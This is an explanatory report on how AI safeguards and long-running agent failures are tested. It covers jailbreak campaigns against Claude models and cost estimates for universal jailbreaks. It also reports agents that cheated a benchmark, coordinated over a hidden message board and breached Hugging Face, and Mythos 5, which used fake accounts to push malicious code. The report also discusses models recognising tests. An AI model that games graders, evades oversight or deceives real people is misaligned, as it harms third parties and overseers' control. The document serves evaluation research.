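Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a company called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking its safeguards against hacking and sent more than 6,500 requests. In each task, the testers tried to reproduce an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a publicly documented flaw. They found no universal jailbreak, and they got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

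They did report 11 candidate breaks across four of the tasks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that the model had given only help that Anthropic's policy allows. In one case the model found and repaired the flaw. In the other ten it supplied defensive or educational material, such as fixes and explanations, without being shown the target or the purpose. Six of those ten sessions led to no working exploit. The other four led to working exploits, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts.

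The result of the campaign depends on which of these cases count.

| What counts as a success | Successes in 74 hours | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Any candidate break | 11 | 6.7 hours |
| A working exploit, with help from a second model | 4 | 18.5 hours |
| A working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, or a universal jailbreak | 0 | At least 25 hours, with 95% confidence |

Anthropic's strict count makes sense for judging whether its safeguards enforce its policy. But a criminal doesn't care about the policy and can use as many models as he likes, so Fable 5.1 helps him only if he can do more with it and the weaker model together than with the weaker model alone. Anthropic expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. It could check this by having the same testers repeat the four sessions without Fable 5.1.

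Two other groups found little. 10a Labs, another testing company, ran more than 6,700 prompts, some automated and some written by hand, and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, which runs attack competitions, used an automated attacker trained on many strategies. It got useful answers to none of 100 harmful requests for information, and to two of 100 requests for information useful in both attack and defence. It also got no working exploits in 24 scenarios that each contained a known flaw. The groups' different approaches help, because one group might have thought of a method that another overlooked.

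Anthropic's own test also uses an automated attacker. The attacker is a version of Anthropic's model without safeguards, and it simulates a human red teamer. It gets feedback when the safeguards have blocked it, and it can rewind the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether it achieved the goal. But the attacker can call the tested model at most 400 times.

Trajectory Labs sent about 88 requests an hour, so 400 calls equal about four and a half hours of its campaign. An attack that takes a thousand calls to develop can't appear in this test. Anthropic repeats the test eight times for each model, which makes the result more precise but doesn't raise the 400-call limit, because no run builds on the others.

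The limit does little harm when the aim is to compare models, because a wide gap is still informative. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in an earlier version of the test, the attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic could check whether the limit prevents many successes by recording the call at which each success occurred. If many came just before call 400, a higher limit would probably produce more.

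### The evidence for Claude Fable 5 at its launch

The most public argument about what a long campaign proves was over Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Its safeguards against hacking included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

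The largest test was a public contest that paid people for jailbreaks. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at around 1,000 hours of work. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Two people had found jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones.

Contestants in the public contest spent those 1,000 hours attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself. They had to work through the contest's website, so they couldn't run heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A private contest did use Fable 5, and nobody succeeded there either, but it received only 2,000 submissions, which is about 20 hours of work at the public contest's pace.

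Specialists got further in much less time. The UK institute, which tested Fable 5's final safeguards, developed a jailbreak in a few hours that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, its testers extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably.

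This is unusually direct evidence of what extra days add, because the same people built on the same attack. The contestants had to complete a whole task and had less freedom in how they worked, so it would be unfair to conclude that a few expert hours are worth more than a thousand hours from the public. The institute also warned against using its testing time as a measure of Fable 5's robustness, because the testing window was short and its testers had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks.

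Trajectory Labs had a similar experience with Opus 4.8 and the new safeguards. It found a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser under an earlier version of the safeguards, but needed five days to make the attack work again on the launch version. A single session would have been too short for that. It spent about five more days on a different technique and found no universal jailbreak.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

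Within three days of the launch, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

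Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also produce the one demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

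On one reading, the campaigns had missed a failure. Anthropic had set the safeguards to block requests of this kind, but outsiders got answers almost immediately. The public contest was unlikely to reveal this, because it rewarded completed attacks, such as exploiting a flaw or writing ransomware, and gave nothing for only a list of flaws. The new classifier also suggests that something had gone wrong.

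The other reading is that everyone agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it mattered. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It describes Amazon's technique as a minor jailbreak that reached into this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak would unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one would unlock a whole class. Amazon's finding was not universal, so it doesn't contradict the result of the 1,000 hours.

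The second reading fits the evidence better, although it doesn't settle how serious the finding was. The UK institute had already obtained answers about finding flaws, and Anthropic had published that result on launch day, so the testers hadn't entirely overlooked this kind of failure. The government evidently disagreed with their decision to treat it as less important than a universal jailbreak.

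Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows only that other models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. A stronger test would have applied the same technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, but Anthropic's published account doesn't describe such a test. The company says, however, that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong.

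A separate dispute began even sooner. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced shortly after the launch that he had got past the restrictions, and published screenshots. Anthropic replied that some of the output hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public. Whether the time to first success was very short, or there was no success at all, depends on which account is accepted.

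After the suspension, Anthropic and its partners drafted a scale that rates the severity of hacking jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors. In one of the draft's examples, a jailbroken model finds a flaw called Log4Shell. That would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

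This is a sensible way to decide which reports to address first. It is less suitable for measuring whether safeguards work, because the score can fall to 0 without any change in the model or its safeguards. The policy can also change. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, so some of what alarmed the government in June may no longer count as a failure. A campaign's result is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers write down beforehand what will count as a success, including lesser successes.

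### Attack cost and large crowds

Hours of work by different people are hard to compare, and hours of computing are even harder. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured effort in money instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The software automatically combines known techniques, and FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models in July 2026.

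| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

Because every model faced the same attacks, the comparison is fairer than one between campaigns by different teams. It also shows that breaking a weakly defended model doesn't take a long campaign. The building blocks of some successful attacks on the weaker models were on public forums, and FAR.AI estimates that a person could find them there in about 15 minutes.

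The $14,000 is a lower limit because the search found nothing, and it applies only to this search method. FAR.AI assumes a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, $14,000 would pay for 70 hours of an expert's time, nearly the length of the Trajectory Labs campaign, but nobody knows whether the expert or the software would make better use of the money.

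The developers of well-defended models have also searched much harder than this. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running a single one of its reference GPUs for about 80 years. FAR.AI's software probably repeated some attacks that OpenAI had already found and fixed. At that stage, a new idea from a person might help more than another year of the same automated search.

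Large crowds are another source of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition against 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. People made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in 30, got an agent to break its rules, for example by giving out private data. For most of the forbidden behaviours, nearly all the agents broke the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, which one person could make in an afternoon.

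The contest before Fable 5's launch had two successes in about 100,000 attempts. The tasks and prizes differed from the earlier competition's, so the two success rates aren't exactly comparable. But the earlier competition shows that crowds find many failures when the target is weak, which makes the few successes in the later contest better evidence that its target was robust.

The UK AI Security Institute also used the competition's data to check whether more capable models are safer, and found only a weak link. A model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort that companies put into them, so a model's capability alone is not a good reason to cut a campaign short.

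### More time or more access

Greater access to a system can save an attacker many hours. For tests in 2025, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it switched off some protections so that they could study the others separately.

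Testing protections separately can take far fewer attempts than testing them together. Suppose, for illustration, that two independent protections each let one attempt in 100 through. Someone who can test them separately needs about 100 tries on average to get past each, or 200 in all. Someone who has to get past both at once, without knowing which one blocked an attempt, needs about 10,000. A campaign with this kind of access can therefore find in a few days what an outsider might not find in months, so the hours it takes shouldn't be quoted as the time a criminal without that access would need.

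The clearest attempt to compare testers with different access was an auditing game, in which researchers hide a fault in a model and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from a reward model, the program that rates replies during training. The model learned which errors the reward model supposedly made and exploited them. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. A user might notice an odd recipe without guessing the objective behind it.

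Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing nothing about the objective or the training. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, studying the model's internal activity and talking to the model. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the objective.

Every team had the same three days, so extra time can't explain the difference. Access is the obvious explanation, because the training data contained documents about the reward model's errors, and anyone who finds them has most of the answer. But only one team lacked access. Even if access made no difference and one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, there was a 25% chance it would be this one. The game also doesn't show that this team would have failed with three more weeks.

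Another difficulty is that the hidden fault was a motive. Conversation can show what a model does, but several motives could produce the same behaviour, and more conversation may not show which one is responsible. A jailbreak is easier to confirm because the attacker can see that it works.

The shop rents its model, so it can't show testers the weights or training data, but it can show them the assistant's standing instructions, the refund policy and records of what the assistant looked up before each reply. Those records may let a tester find out in minutes that the assistant gave a wrong refund because it never checked the delivery date. A tester who sees only the chat window could spend days guessing at the cause.

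## Failures found in large-scale and live operation

Even testers with full access to a model may see nothing wrong until many copies of it run at once or one copy reaches a real system. Two such failures came to light in July 2026. Both happened during tests of hacking ability, so the testers had detailed records of what the agents did.

### The message board at OpenAI

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after a security incident. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for several days. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all the agents installed software from the same internal server.

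METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to find out what happened next. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had discovered that they could leave each other messages on the shared server. About 1,200 used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

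| Event | Date and time (UTC) | Hours after the first recorded runs began |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents are exchanging messages | 8 July, by 17:00 | 20 |
| An agent starts the main message board | 8 July, 23:00 | 26 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:40 | 61 |
| The same agent finds a way into Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:40 | 80 |
| Most messages on the board are about the attack | 11 July, 16:00 | 91 |
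| Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons | 12 July, 01:30 | 100 |

These hours give the age of the evaluation and not of each agent, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

Most of the agents involved were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks, but they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader. They attacked Hugging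 Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include the check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents had begun communicating by 12 May, when one left a note during training asking others for a missing file. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July security incident didn't know about the board or understand its importance. That incident began on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use crashed the shared server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, but agents were communicating again within a day of the restart.

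Security staff, not the evaluation's results, eventually exposed the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its network, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face.

### What a lone agent could have shown

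A similar case at OpenAI showed that the tendency to cheat by breaking into things was visible even in a single agent. During training, an agent that had to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward.

It is less clear whether one agent could have carried out the whole attack. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. A lone agent can't do this because its run ends if the experiment goes wrong. But a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, although it was looking for credentials because others on the board wanted them. METR couldn't settle the question by experiment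 because OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

Starting a message board seems to have been much rarer than joining one. METR describes two agents, out of tens of thousands, that started separate boards. If no other agent would have started one, the rate was roughly one in 10,000, which is too rare for most tests to detect. The true rate may be higher, because later agents had no need to start a board when one already existed. By contrast, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. But these agents had already chosen to take part in the board, and OpenAI found others that read the messages and refused.

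Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined in very quickly. The board already held days of other agents' discoveries, so these newcomers could go wrong without days of history of their own. Human testers' notes serve the same purpose in a sustained campaign.

The shop's assistant could have a milder version of this problem without any hacking. Suppose that in every conversation it can read the notes in a customer's record and add to them. If it wrongly records in one conversation that the shop has agreed to a refund, it may treat that note as permission in later ones. Thirty test sessions with blank customer records can't reveal this.

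### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered an incident in its own testing on 28 July. It had been testing seven models on tasks such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

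In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions as they ran. The institute found out three days after the first unsanctioned action, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network.

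Some task prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible by permitted means. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

The problem appeared in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten independent runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing it at least once. The runs were not entirely independent, however, because one agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The 21% may therefore overstate how often an agent would do this without help.

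### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the run from the point where the model was about to submit its code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

The original run was so long that the system had replaced its history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the task's limits.

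After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said it would cause harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

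An honest mistake therefore doesn't explain the behaviour well. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers use them. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the same conclusion.

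The model's answers also got worse as the attack went on. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, and it increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of the 25, another model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime suggested the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack from the start of each replay, so the attack didn't depend on this further drift in its stated view.

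### Separating the possible causes

Each incident combined long runs, several agents, contact with real systems and missing safeguards. The table shows how far the evidence separates them.

| Possible cause | OpenAI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Knowledge built up over days, but newcomers joined the attack quickly | 50 more turns were enough, starting from a summary of a long run |
| Number of agents | Necessary for the message board; effect on the attack untested | Unnecessary for the worst case, though some agents reused others' work |
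| Live access | A real shared server made communication possible; effect of a simulated one untested | Unnecessary for the behaviour, but necessary for real harm |
| Disabled safeguards | Large effect in a later test | Untested, because the classifiers were off in every replay |

The effect of safeguards at OpenAI is the clearest result. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Several things differed at once in that comparison, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

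Monitoring might also have limited the damage. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is judging this in hindsight, though, and such a system works less well when the reasoning sounds innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident because the model had argued that its actions were acceptable.

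That incident was one of four described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, a Claude model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system. The safeguards were off here too. Live access turned behaviour that would have been harmless in a simulation into a real intrusion, but these cases don't show that it makes a model more likely to attack.

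One of the four incidents happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed until Anthropic found it in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious as the four.

The effects of duration and the number of agents are hardest to separate in the OpenAI case, because the board grew as the runs went on. A fair comparison would run the same model on the same impossible tasks both alone and in a large group, each for a few hours and for several days. The lone agents would need the same total computing time as the group.

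### Whether a short test would have caught them

There is a good case that short tests would have found these failures. Both groups of agents were trying to complete tasks that were, or seemed to be, impossible, and such tasks are easy to include in a test. A random sample of ten ExploitGym tasks has a 92% chance of including at least one that no OpenAI model had solved. The warning signs were also known. On 21 July, four days before the first action in its own incident, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In the replays, 50 turns were sometimes enough for Mythos 5 to show the behaviour, and UK AISI later found the same behaviour in invented, simulated scenarios.

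But cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger or breaking into a company, and the institute says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. The researchers could keep the replays short only because they already had a summary of the long run. If a tester had started a single ExploitGym agent with an empty history and stopped after 90 minutes, there would have been no message board to find.

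The obvious short test of asking the model would have been misleading, because once Mythos 5 had a few facts about the maintainer, it usually gave the right answer and attacked anyway.

Newer models may also recognise a staged test. Later Claude models attacked much less often in the institute's simulations, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. If suspicion explains it, the absence of attacks in a short simulation is weak evidence of how a model will behave in real work.

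The objection is therefore stronger for Mythos 5 than for the OpenAI agents. Mythos 5 acted mostly alone and did so in about a fifth of its runs. To catch the OpenAI agents in advance, a tester would have had to realise that a server for installing software could also carry messages. By late May, though, one of OpenAI's own teams had seen the agents use the server this way, so the company no longer needed a test to discover it.

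## Reproducing long-run failures in short tests

Once a team knows that a failure exists, it may be able to reproduce it without waiting days, by building a short test that starts close to the point of failure. Hardware engineers have a similar problem, because they need to know before they sell a part how long it will last.

### Accelerated life tests

In accelerated life testing, engineers put a part under more stress than usual, record the early failures and calculate how long the part would last in ordinary use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. A test machine that does 112 loads a week has an acceleration factor of 14, so half the bearings should fail within about ten months. Multiplying time in the test by this factor gives the equivalent time in normal use.

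This calculation assumes that only the number of loads matters. If the bearing also rusts while the machine stands idle, the test will overestimate its life.

Many electronic parts fail through slow physical or chemical changes that heat speeds up. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (2025), about electronics for a neutrino detector, uses a standard formula for the acceleration factor:

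*A* = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*_normal − 1/*T*_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, *k* is the Boltzmann constant, and *E* is the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up the failure. Engineers estimate *E* by recording how long parts last at several raised temperatures and fitting a line to the results.

Suppose engineers test a part at 85°C that normally runs at 25°C. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, the factor is about 96, and 1,000 hours of testing represent 11 years of use. If *E* is 0.5, the factor is only 26, and the same test represents three years. *Application of accelerated life testing in human reliability analysis* (2022) warns that extrapolating from high stress to normal conditions introduces statistical error. The formula may also be wrong for the part, so engineers need to check the factor against parts that have run for a long time at normal temperature.

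Engineers can also measure gradual deterioration without waiting for a failure. *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2021) calls this accelerated degradation testing. It suits software aging because testers can send a server extra traffic and measure how fast its memory fills. If a leak depends only on the number of requests, one that would fill the memory in five months at normal load should fill it in about a week at 20 times that load. But too much traffic can crash a server in ways that normal use never would.

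### Starting from a late point

To test for a failure at turn 50 of a conversation, a tester can supply the first 49 turns. The shop could write a long complaint in which the assistant has already waived the rule on opened goods, and ask the model for only the next reply. Repeating this a thousand times would require the model to generate far fewer replies than holding a thousand long conversations. Menon and colleagues used this method when they gave newer models a trading history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted.

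A tester can also save a real run partway through and continue from the copy. For a chatbot, the copy is mostly text, but an agent also needs its files, databases and tools as they were at that moment. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to rerun an agent's task. Testers can give a new model the tool results recorded in the original run, or they can repeat the original plan on live systems, which will have changed since. Recorded results work well until the new model makes a tool call that has no recorded result.

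Either way, the test measures how often the model fails from a chosen history, but not how often it would reach that history by itself. The chance of failure in a full run depends on both:

chance of failure in a full run = Σ (chance of reaching history *h*) × (chance of failure from *h*)

The sum covers all the histories the model might have when the test starts. Suppose the shop's assistant gives a wrong refund in 30% of tests that start after it has waived the rule. If it waives the rule in only one in 200 long conversations, and never gives a wrong refund otherwise, the overall rate is 0.15%. A manager who took 30% as the overall rate would overestimate it by a factor of 200. If the prepared history came from another model, the tested model might never reach it.

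This gap can be large. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack in every replay that didn't forbid it, but overstepped in only about a fifth of its original runs. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes a related formal argument that scoring a fixed set of replies the model didn't write can misstate the model's risk in actual use.

### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations give testers a large supply of histories, so they don't have to invent them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The team takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies. Three of the researchers described an earlier version of the method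 in December 2025.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, it compared the forecasts with real use. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time.

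Forecasting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays did about as well overall as assuming that no rate would change from the previous model, though they did better where rates had changed substantially. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

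To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own release. The largest errors remained even with the right histories, so the main cause was a mismatch between the test environment and the real product. Without that mismatch, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This check is useful because it distinguishes errors caused by the conversation history from those caused by the environment.

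The environment is even more important for agents. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, a model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. Another model, acting as judge, tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both the simulator and the judge used GPT-5.4, though, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

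Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In a related experiment, OpenAI replayed a similar number of conversations with five models, going back to o3.

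The team samples individual turns, so these replays include late turns from long conversations. However, the new model writes only one reply, so any drift in the history comes from its predecessor. The replay can't show whether the new model would have gone wrong through a series of its own small concessions. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But the published rates are averages over all sampled turns, so they could look accurate even if the method missed most failures after turn 50.

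Replaying a million conversations also has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

After the July 2026 incident in its hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a short test for the same kind of failure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute checked OpenAI's new model for this behaviour before its public release.

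Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target uses. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios in which an agent had to solve a difficult hacking challenge and seemed to have internet access by accident. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, which replaced many hours of real work. Other models simulated every website, person and tool result, so nobody could be harmed.

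The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. Astra reached the worst stage, trying to get malicious code into an outside project, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs reached the turn limit while the agent was still working towards an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

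The choice of scenarios tends to raise Astra's rate, because ten of the 100 were those where it had overstepped most often in early tests. It reached the worst stage in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If the 29% covers all 500 runs, Astra's rate on the other 90 scenarios was still about 26%, while Sol's was at most 7%, so the selection doesn't explain the difference between the models.

However, the 29% does not estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary work, because the researchers had asked for scenarios likely to produce the behaviour and the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. The wording of the task also mattered. On the ten selected scenarios, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced how often the worst outcome occurred from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

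Letting the runs continue exposed behaviour that a test of a single reply would have missed. In 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action, which would have looked careful if the test had ended there. The only answer it ever got was an automatic message telling it to continue and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this message as permission.

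Souly and colleagues also tried scenarios without a summary of earlier work, and Astra again took unsanctioned actions, so the summary wasn't necessary for the behaviour. We can't tell whether the summary changed the rate, because the scenarios with and without it were different.

The test is also narrow. It looks for a kind of attack already known from the July incidents, and Souly and colleagues say they are very unlikely to have found every relevant form of misconduct. For example, each simulated agent worked alone, so nothing like the message board at OpenAI could have appeared.

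OpenAI's replays are less restricted, since an automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar problems. Williams and colleagues found that this audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour. Old conversations also can't contain situations that only a new tool makes possible.

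### When models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can recognise a test. They had GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to base many of these judgements on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

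A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested during a task, so the researchers also looked for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, at similar rates in the replayed conversations, and in 62% to 76% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests.

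The model in the Astra simulations may have behaved worse when it suspected a test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better. It sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that its target wasn't real, but it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence that things were fake was false. It once decided that a file's fingerprint was fake because it thought the fingerprint had 63 characters, when it had 64. Souly and colleagues think suspicion may have contributed to the attacks but can't tell how much.

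Prepared histories add another clue, because a model may notice that it didn't write the replies attributed to it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions, such as whether a model preferred indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text favouring the option the model normally rejected. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it had been placed, and never disowned text it had written.

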